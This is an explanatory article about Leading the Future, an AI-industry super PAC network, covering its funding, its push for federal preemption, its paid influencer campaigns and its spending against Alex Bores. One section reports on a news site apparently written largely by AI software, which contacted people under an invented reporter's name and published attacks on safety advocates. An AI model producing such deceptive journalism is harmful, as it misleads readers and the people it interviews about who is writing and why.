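# Leading the Future: the pro-AI industry super PAC network

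## How the network is built, led and funded

Leading the Future (LTF) is a network of American political committees and an allied nonprofit through which artificial intelligence investors and executives spend money on elections. The network, which began in August 2025, backs candidates of both major parties who favour light regulation of AI under a single national law, and opposes those who favour strict state rules. Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, president of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, and his wife, Anna. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a web page that tracks the network's money, it spent $37.6 million on direct appeals to voters in 50 races in the 2026 elections. More than a fifth of that went towards opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety law for his state.

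### Super PACs and the nonprofits beside them

American law limits what one person may give to a candidate's campaign. Donors who want to spend more can give to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. A super PAC may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE explained in *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Such spending has grown since the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in Citizens United v. FEC. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center dates the rise of corporations and the very rich as election funders to that case. The Center is not a neutral source, since it wants the ruling's legal framework overturned.

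A super PAC mostly buys independent expenditures, which are advertisements, mailings or text messages that openly urge people to elect or defeat a named candidate and are arranged without the campaign's help. It must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law, who gave it money and whom it paid.

A 501(c)(4), named after a clause of the tax code, is a "social welfare" nonprofit that works under looser rules. It can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and judge his or her record on AI. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, if the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total. It does not have to name its donors, so critics call this dark money.

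### The Fairshake model

LTF's organisers took their plan from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), in 2024 Fairshake built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and sent money to allies or possible allies in both parties. Sledge puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars, while a news article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted puts it at $200 million.

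Fairshake punished few people, and Katie Porter was the best known of them. When Porter, a Democratic congresswoman, ran in California's 2024 Senate primary, Fairshake ran television ads that attacked her character and never mentioned cryptocurrency. She had polled well early on but came third, with 15 per cent of the vote. It is hard to establish whether the ads caused her defeat, because the race had several strong candidates. But according to the New Yorker's account, which Coinlive republished, Fairshake's supporters did not much care about Porter and wanted the ads to do more than damage her. The obvious further use is deterrence, since any legislator who watched that primary could see that voting against the industry might bring similar attacks.

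### The launch

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, held talks before the network was formed. Lehane had helped launch Fairshake and also advised Greg Brockman on political giving. LTF registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025 and went public ten days later as a $100 million venture. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) listed the Brockmans and the AI search company Perplexity among the early backers. The investors Ron Conway of SV Angel and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, joined them.

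OpenAI itself does not appear among the donors. ArcaMax reported that the large AI companies have stressed their independence from the political groups. OpenAI is formally independent, since the Brockmans gave as individuals, but Lehane's part in the founding talks makes the separation less clear.

Fairshake had kept to Congress, but LTF's founders also planned to intervene in the states, starting with New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to the launch report that Newstalk ZB carried. LTF would add a nonprofit to answer "anti-innovation narratives" and score lawmakers on their AI positions. The timing of the launch reflected Congress's recent failure to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction risks from AI, called the $100 million a "Hail Mary pass" by an industry that had lost the vote. LTF's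 two leaders saw themselves as responding to "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and said they would be the counterforce.

### A Republican and a Democrat

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto lead the network. Moffatt comes from Republican politics, though he started on Michael Bloomberg's 2001 campaign for mayor of New York. He then worked at the Republican National Committee, co-founded the digital consulting firm Targeted Victory in 2009 and worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. The marketing group Stagwell has controlled Targeted Victory since 2018, and Moffatt became Stagwell's global chair for communications and advocacy in 2025.

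Vlasto is a Democrat from New York. He was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer in the mid-2000s, then chief of staff in Governor Andrew Cuomo's office from 2011 to 2014. He later advised Cuomo over sexual harassment allegations. He is also a spokesman for Fairshake, which makes him the most direct link between the two networks.

The network plans to spend in both parties' primaries, so it needs people whom each party's consultants and candidates will deal with, and its two leaders meet that need. The paperwork reflects the same division, with Vlasto listed as treasurer of the committee for Democratic races.

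The staff beneath them lean more Republican. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* identified several former executives of the consultancy, Targeted Victory, across the operation. Nathan Leamer, who runs the nonprofit Build American AI, was a vice president there. Jill Barclay, the nonprofit's legal president, was a managing director at the firm and had also been treasurer of a group in the cryptocurrency campaign. Josh Arnold left the firm to lobby on AI for Andreessen Horowitz.

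In October 2025, NBC News reported in *'Slap in the face'* that Trump officials resented the super PAC, whose backers included Trump donors, for planning to help Democrats as well as Republicans. Nobody had consulted the administration before the launch. One official told NBC that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would not have the president's blessing, and advised donors to "think twice".

LTF kept the design, and in December it sent equal sums to its Democratic and Republican arms. It also pledged $5 million for Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* relayed reports that the pledge was meant to strengthen relations with the White House. Trump's allies meanwhile had their own group. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by the White House adviser David Sacks,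 planned to score lawmakers on their loyalty to the president's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

### The path of a dollar

Leading the Future is the network's parent committee. It collects money and passes it on, mainly to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones, and runs no election ads itself. Each of the two received $5 million on 15 December 2025 and another $5 million on 24 February 2026. Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that each received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026.

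The parent also gave $500,000 in October 2025 to Build American AI, which runs issue ads, and $3 million in March 2026 to American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported Donalds. A fourth federal super PAC in the network, Building the Future, appeared late in the campaign to help candidates friendly to data centres. It had spent $2.5 million by 1 December, all of it on one Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

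One can follow a dollar through the main channel in the spring of 2026:

1. On 11 February Andreessen Horowitz paid $25 million to the parent.
2. On 24 February the parent sent $5 million of its funds to Think Big.
3. On 11 March Think Big paid $277,827 to a company called Lantern Production Consultants for "digital media placement".
4. Somebody then bought the advertising space, and an ad went out under Think Big's name.

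The public trail stops between the third step and the fourth, because Think Big reports no payee beyond Lantern. A voter who looks up the sponsor will find Think Big, then LTF, then the investors. The same money also pays for opposite partisan messages to different voters. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) found two such ads, neither of which mentioned AI. A Think Big ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and an American Mission ad called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

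Think Big's first ad attacking Bores can be matched to a donor, which normally isn't possible because contributions mix in a bank account. Think Big paid $118,350 for the ad on 10 December 2025, five days before its parent's first transfer. The only contribution it had reported receiving by then was $500,000 from Conway.

The network's parent organization spent only about $890,000 on operations from its founding to the end of March 2026. Roughly three quarters of that went to one firm, Prusik Partners of Henderson, Nevada, for management and strategy consulting, legal fees and similar expenses.

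### What came in, and what people said came in

Leading the Future (committee C00916114) reported nearly all the money in two filings, both titled *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), one covering August to December 2025 and the other January to March 2026. Think Big and American Mission reported the smaller gifts they received in their own filings.

| Donor | Date | Recipient | Amount |
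|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | 22 August 2025 | LTF (parent) | $25 million |
| Perplexity | 22 August 2025 | LTF (parent) | $100,000 |
| Greg Brockman | 12 September 2025 | LTF (parent) | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman | 12 September 2025 | LTF (parent) | $12.5 million |
| Ron Conway | 21 October 2025 | Think Big | $500,000 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | by 31 December 2025 | American Mission | $250,000 |
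| Andreessen Horowitz | 11 February 2026 | LTF (parent) | $25 million |

These gifts total $75.85 million, and two sources account for almost 99 per cent of the total. The parent received $75.1 million. Citation Needed gives the same figure for the parent over the whole election cycle, so no other large donor gave after February.

Most published totals that differ from this one measure something else. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put receipts for 2025 at $50.8 million, which matches the parent's $50.3 million (including interest) plus Conway's gift to Think Big.

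LTF has announced much larger totals than its super PACs have reported. In January 2026 it told reporters that the whole network, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in 2025 and had $70 million in hand. The three super PACs reported raising only about $51 million and having just under $50 million in hand. The other $74 million or so that LTF said it had raised either went to the nonprofit, which doesn't have to disclose it, or had only been promised.

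Pledges probably made up a good part of the announced total. By LTF's figures, $55 million had either left the network or never arrived, and the three super PACs had paid out less than $2 million. Unless Build American AI had spent the rest within a few months, donors had not yet paid it. By April the announced total had passed $140 million, which *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter, describes as "contributions and commitments". The second $25 million that the Brockmans promised, for example, does not appear in the filings.

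The Campaign Legal Center and Koltai both added up FEC entries to reach a figure of $125 million, which is unrelated to LTF's and is wrong because it counts some contributions twice. When Andreessen Horowitz gives $25 million, the filing lists the firm's payment and then attributes half to each of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Adding the firm's $50 million to the founders' $50 million therefore overstates the parent's income by $50 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) counts the money once and arrives at $75.5 million, including interest. Citation Needed's combined total of $80.8 million also seems to double-count $5 million that the parent moved to Think Big.

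### The Delaware companies

On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint with the FEC about payments by two of the network's super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. By the end of April, Think Big had paid $6.5 million, about 97 per cent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid more than $4 million, about 95 per cent of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Both use mailbox shops in Nevada as their address, and neither has a website. The Center could find no client for either one outside the LTF network. Yet the two super PACs reported paying them for polling, research, television and digital advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting, which a campaign would usually buy from specialist firms.

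Through April, the two committees paid all of their independent expenditures to Lantern and Summit Ridge. Citation Needed's count of those expenditures has since grown to $35 million, so if the practice continued, well over $30 million has passed through the two companies.

A committee may legally hire a contractor who hires subcontractors, and it does not always have to name the subcontractors. Under a 1983 FEC opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, it may name only the main contractor if that firm is separate from the committee, bargains with it at arm's length and expects to have other customers. The Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions and exist to hide who does the work. It cites cases in which the FEC acted, including the 1996 Senate campaign of Louis "Woody" Jenkins, who paid a phone-bank company through his media firm because the company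 had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. The Center is also concerned that without the names, nobody can check whether a super PAC and a candidate use the same consultant, which can be evidence of illegal coordination.

The evidence is circumstantial, though the matching dates and addresses are hard to explain as coincidence. The Center concedes that public records don't show whether either company has its own officers or staff. The law is also less settled than the complaint's main argument suggests. In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC, formerly Donald Trump's 2020 campaign committee, partly because they read the law as requiring a committee to report whom its contractor pays only if the contractor merely passes money to the intended recipient. On that reading, Think Big and American Mission would have a defence if Lantern and Summit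 Ridge did any real work in planning or managing the ads. The Center calls the reading legally flawed and is fighting the dismissal in court.

When the Center filed its complaint, the commission was already unlikely to rule before the November vote. It needs four members to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and in May 2026 it had gone more than a year without them, NOTUS reported in a story on another of the Center's complaints. It also had a backlog of hundreds of cases. Both super PACs kept spending into the autumn.

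## What it wants from the law, and its campaigns to persuade the public

LTF wants Congress to pass a single national AI law that overrides state laws, an approach known as federal preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating an entire subject. If Congress did so for AI, it could override measures such as New York's RAISE Act, which places safety and disclosure duties on developers of the most advanced models.

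### A short programme

The network has published more aims than proposed rules. At its launch, it promised a "clear, high-level policy agenda" for Washington and the states (Georgia CEO, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025). Fortune (2025) expected it to follow White House adviser David Sacks, who sided with industry on regulation. In April 2026, Moffatt and Vlasto told Axios they would judge candidates by their commitment to a "national regulatory framework" that creates American jobs and protects safety. LTF also says it accepts guardrails.

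In these statements, LTF says who should write the rules but very little about what the rules should be. Its wording on guardrails could cover both a ban on sexual deepfakes and a government power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Its only firm test for a candidate is whether he or she wants Congress to act in place of the states. This vagueness is useful because the network needs people in both parties who can pass the test.

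### The case for one law, and the replies

Moffatt and Vlasto object above all to a "patchwork of regulation", a phrase SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted at the launch. A developer usually sells the same AI model in every state. If every state writes its own law, the developer must either follow the strictest one everywhere or pay lawyers to sort out the differences, and small companies can least afford that. This is a fair argument for a national standard, but it is weaker against the RAISE Act, which applies only to the largest developers and which Governor Kathy Hochul brought close to California's equivalent before she signed it.

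State legislators and safety advocates reply that a national standard has to exist before it can replace state rules. Congress has passed no equivalent protections, so preemption alone would leave a gap. *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, also objected that one of the 2026 bills "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A floor lets states go further than Congress, as the federal minimum wage does, but a ceiling would stop them from doing so even when a new kind of harm appears.

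The advocates fear losing measures like a New York bill on chatbots and children, which both houses of the state legislature passed unanimously in June 2026. The bill would forbid chatbots from promoting self-harm to minors, simulating human relationships with them or encouraging them to keep secrets from adults, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

LTF's leaders also say that light regulation is crucial in the race with China. This is true only if state rules slow American developers enough to matter. Publishing a safety plan costs a large developer little compared with training a model, but waiting for official permission to release the model could take months. The China argument is therefore much stronger against licensing than against disclosure laws such as New York's. It also applies equally to a strict federal law, so it supports light rules more than national ones.

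Similarly, even if AI brings the jobs and better health care that the network promises, it does not follow that Congress alone should regulate it. Many critics also doubt that it will bring jobs. According to Axios, advocacy groups wrote to a number of Democrats in April 2026 asking them to refuse LTF's support. The groups listed threats to jobs among the public's worries about AI, along with rising costs, harms to children and deepfakes.

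### Preemption in Congress

Congress came closest to preemption in 2025. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill, with no federal safety rules in exchange, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November Republicans were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, which passed without it.

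President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that were too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them, and he asked White House advisers to draft a preemption bill. But an executive order cannot repeal state laws, which stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

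In 2026 the bills began to pair limits on state laws with requirements for AI companies. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). LTF has spent about $259,000 supporting Obernolte's candidacy.

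House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project said it would trade away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection. Whether it would do so depends partly on what counts as AI development, which a court could take to cover the design of a children's chatbot or only the training of the underlying model. The Tech Oversight Project also released a poll in which majorities in both sponsors' districts opposed weakening state laws on chatbots and catastrophic risks, though a campaign group's own poll should be read with some caution.

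By September, Senate negotiators were considering a tougher bill. The draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A candidate could support that draft and truthfully claim to favour a national framework, even though a federal power to block models goes well beyond the light regulation that LTF's donors have paid to promote.

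Neither draft moved quickly. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but expected no quick result, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*.

By early December Congress had still not overridden the states. The November elections made a bare moratorium less likely, because many members of the new Congress want stricter rules. But the president, who prefers a light touch, can veto any bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, hoped this division would push both sides towards a modest federal law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thought a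 federal standard could follow, but did not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws.

### Build American AI

While Congress argued, LTF's nonprofit, Build American AI, tried to change voters' minds. Nathan Leamer, a former adviser to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, took charge of it in November 2025 to fight state AI rules. That month it began a $10 million advertising campaign for a national law. The campaign also mattered for state bills, since state legislators have less reason to spend a session on AI if they expect Congress to take over the subject.

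The group later began defending data centres, which many voters of both parties oppose. In one social media post, it wrote "Data centers are not evil" and called them "job providers". Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, put the group's spending in the tens of millions of dollars and reported that it claimed cash reserves of $50 million. If that figure is right, the reserves may account for much of the gap between LTF's announced total and its super PACs' filings.

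Build American AI also boasts of nearly a million "grassroots" supporters. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston's April 2026 investigation in the newsletter Model Republic, reports that the group recruited them through extensive paid advertising. Advocacy groups often recruit this way, but supporters who respond to an advertisement are weaker evidence of public feeling than those who join unprompted.

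In Florida, the network opposed state AI regulation by backing a candidate for governor. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, had asked his legislature for state AI protections and spoken against federal preemption. LTF backed Byron Donalds to succeed him and transferred $3 million to American Mission Florida for that purpose. Federal filings do not show what the committee bought with the money, including how much went to advertising, because Florida's political committees report their spending to the state.

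### The paid influencers

In the spring of 2026, marketing agencies offered social media influencers money to promote Build American AI's message about China. They approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers the influencer business, and she exposed the campaign in WIRED in May. Some deals paid $5,000 for a single TikTok video, according to extracts from her article reprinted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. An employee of SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the goal was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reported that the suggested themes included jobs, data privacy and national security.

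The Tech Oversight Project (2026) said in a statement on the WIRED article that the agencies wanted "left-of-center" influencers whose followers were mostly women interested in lifestyle and family, and that the resulting posts did not disclose who had paid for them. Election law generally does not require influencers to disclose payment for posts about issues, so the secrecy was probably legal. But a viewer might weigh a warning about China differently if she knew that investors in American AI companies had paid for it.

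OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with LTF or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. But in June, Leamer referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter at Transformer, according to Obsolete. OpenAI again denied it. The message is weak evidence that OpenAI is a funder, since Leamer may have meant the Brockmans. The distinction may not matter much in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist there, wrote that congressional staff routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what LTF wants.

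### The Wire by Acutus

Johnston's investigation was mainly about The Wire by Acutus, a news site that had published 94 articles in under four months without naming an editor or reporter. It began when Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen" who wanted written answers for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. Johnston could not find any such journalist.

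He ran all 94 articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classified only three as human work. Such detectors can be wrong, but the site's public code supported the result. The code included a button to generate a story draft and fields for an "AI interviewer". The site's records showed that a person typically published an article ten seconds after resolving the last problem the automated review had found. Together, this is strong evidence that software wrote most of the site and probably interviewed people for it.

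About 15 per cent of the articles were about AI, and these tended to attack regulation and its supporters. One criticised John Sherman, a safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus also named the clients of his unrelated video business and asked each one whether it would keep working with him.

The evidence tying Acutus to LTF is weaker. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Novus lists Targeted Victory, the consultancy that Moffatt co-founded, as a client. From this Johnston inferred that LTF might be using Acutus to push its agenda, though his subtitle made the stronger claim that the super PAC appeared to be funding the site. Futurism called the connection "not a smoking gun".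 Many of the site's other articles favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency firms and Republican Senate candidates, which suggests that it served a range of paying clients. Johnston is also not neutral, since he works for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and believes that the same political operation had targeted him through an anonymous account.

LTF replied, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article." It said that an outside vendor seemed to have used Acutus without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract. The reply indicates that someone LTF was paying had used the site, but it remains unproven whether anyone at LTF knew or whether its money paid for the articles about safety advocates. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* described a smear campaign that "appears to lead to OpenAI", which goes even further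 beyond the evidence. Acutus stopped publishing after the story broke, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

### "Jonathan Doomer"

Leamer has attacked AI's critics under his own name. The newsletter Nonzero reported that he did so in the week when Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online discussion of AI as a threat to human existence. In June 2026 Lorenz and the Midas Project reported that Build American AI also had links to anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear an AI catastrophe. Another, @JonathanDoomer, pretended to be one of those people.

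The second account posted violent material, including a reply to a warning about AI that paired a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". The reply appeared two weeks before an attack on the property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, though the timing is not evidence that it played any part in the attack. People associated with the super PAC had blamed this sort of language from AI's critics for the attacks on Altman, but this account was linked to their own side.

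The Tech Oversight Project called the posts "false-flag calls for violence". Posing as an opponent fits the usual meaning of a false flag, but it is more debatable whether a rifle meme amounts to a call for violence. It is also unclear how senior a person in the network approved the posts. The group also said that the accounts' content spread almost entirely through LTF's affiliates, including Vlasto. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy, which does not deny that they were part of it.

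## The campaign against Alex Bores

LTF's top target in 2026 was Alex Bores, a Democrat who has represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the New York State Assembly since 2023. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, whose customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. In October 2025 he entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from Congress. Nadler's district, New York's 12th, covers the middle of Manhattan and is so heavily Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect decide the election. AI investors took an interest because Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act.

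### What the RAISE Act requires

The state legislature passed the bill in June 2025, in a stricter form than the one that will take effect. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, the most powerful kind, to write and publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also banned them from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a crime that an AI system committed without meaningful human involvement. This ban was the clause most likely to delay a product, because a developer and the attorney general could easily disagree about which risks were unreasonable.

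Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a milder version of the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a New York governor can negotiate changes, known as chapter amendments, to a bill that has already passed. According to City & State (2025), Hochul first proposed text that copied California's AI safety law almost word for word, and legislators then won a few stronger terms. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, quoted her complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

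Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. The agreed amendments followed on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year |
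| Harm in question | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must follow its own published safety plan |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
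| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. A large developer must publish a plan explaining how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours instead of the usual 72.

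Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model and report incidents, but the clause that sets the million-dollar fines covers only large developers.

The amended RAISE Act is still slightly stricter than California's law in places. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also creates an office to oversee developers, who must fund it. But New York's law, unlike California's, does not protect employees who report dangers.

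LTF opposed the original RAISE Act bill but accepted the amended one, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). It spent roughly $8.2 million against Bores, but only the first ad, at about $118,000, came before Hochul signed the bill. So the campaign cannot have been mainly an attempt to stop the RAISE Act. It could still keep the law's author out of Congress and warn other legislators, which was the purpose of the Fairshake model.

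### From the patchwork to Palantir

LTF named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025, weeks after he entered the race. In a statement quoted in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), its leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI. The group first promised to spend "millions" and three weeks later raised that to at least $10 million, according to Bores's *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), but it never spent that much.

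Bores used the announcement to stress his technical training and ask for donations, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker*. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) congratulated him the same day on becoming the super PAC's first target. By February, most of the contributions to his campaign had come from outside New York City, and only 12 per cent had come from inside the district.

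LTF first attacked Bores with the same argument it makes in Washington. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, quotes an early ad that warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". This was an unpromising message for a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where a rival candidate, Assembly Member Micah Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

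In January LTF's Democratic arm, Think Big, turned to Bores's work at Palantir, spending $326,000 on a television and digital ad that accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE" (City & State, 2026). CNN's David Wright, in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, described an ad whose narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling its claims "false and defamatory".

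The ad exaggerated Bores's connection to ICE. He did work for Palantir while ICE was a customer, and at one point he led work for US government clients. But the projects he is known for there involved the Justice Department's investigation of pharmacies that overprescribed opioids, and work for health and veterans' agencies. He says he quit because he disagreed with the company's decision to renew its ICE contract. Later reporting gave conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputes. His campaign told City & State (2026) that he supports abolishing ICE. Voters could reasonably ask about his years at Palantir, but having worked there is not evidence that he built ICE's tools.

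LTF was also an awkward source for the accusation, because one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Bores's supporters sometimes overstated this connection. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal to people who worry about AI safety, referred to a PAC "sponsored by Palantir". LTF's super PACs have not reported Palantir as a donor, and Lonsdale's company gave to the Republican arm, not to Think Big. The greater contradiction was in the network's message, since investors who wanted light regulation of technology companies were paying to tell liberal voters that a technology company had done harm.

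Bores made the attacks central to his campaign. He said AI billionaires feared him because he had passed a strong safety law, and that voters had to choose between regulating the powerful and leaving them alone. Guardrails Alliance, a progressive super PAC that supported him, spent $250,000 on two videos about the billionaires' efforts to stop him, Whitney Curry Wimbish reported in the American Prospect. The state's AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, also backed him, according to The Nation (2026).

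LTF replied that Bores was the one an AI company had bought. Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send him to Congress. Rival candidates also used this argument. Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, told Bores he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

### The money on each side

By 19 February 2026, LTF had spent $1.1 million against Bores. A super PAC from Public First, the rival network that Anthropic helps to fund, entered the race that day with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Four months later, Bores's side had spent much more than LTF.

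How much more depends on which groups one counts. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported about $13 million for Public First's network alone. Using federal filings, Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks together, which also leaves about $13 million after subtracting LTF's share.

The $19 million figure comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) and covers every super PAC that backed Bores over AI safety. The extra $6 million or so would include spending by You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who pledged about $3.5 million. It would also include spending by Guardrails Alliance, whose backers are unions and progressive groups.

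The contest was therefore not simply Anthropic's money against OpenAI's. OpenAI is not a reported donor to LTF. Anthropic's gifts went to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections, according to Sledge. That condition has a limited effect, because a gift for other work can free up a group's remaining money for campaigns. But Public First also had other donors. Larsen said he became involved because of threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation, so by his account LTF's attack brought in some of the money that opposed it.

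Most reports of an AI spending war omit the roughly $10 million that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, spent supporting Lasher. Together with LTF's $8.2 million, that brought outside spending against Bores or for Lasher, who beat him, to about $18 million, compared with about $19 million for Bores.

### Why Bores lost

Lasher won with about 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35 per cent, and Schlossberg came a distant third. NOTUS described the result as one of LTF's first victories in a competitive election. Some thought the attack had made Bores a contender, and others thought it had made little difference.

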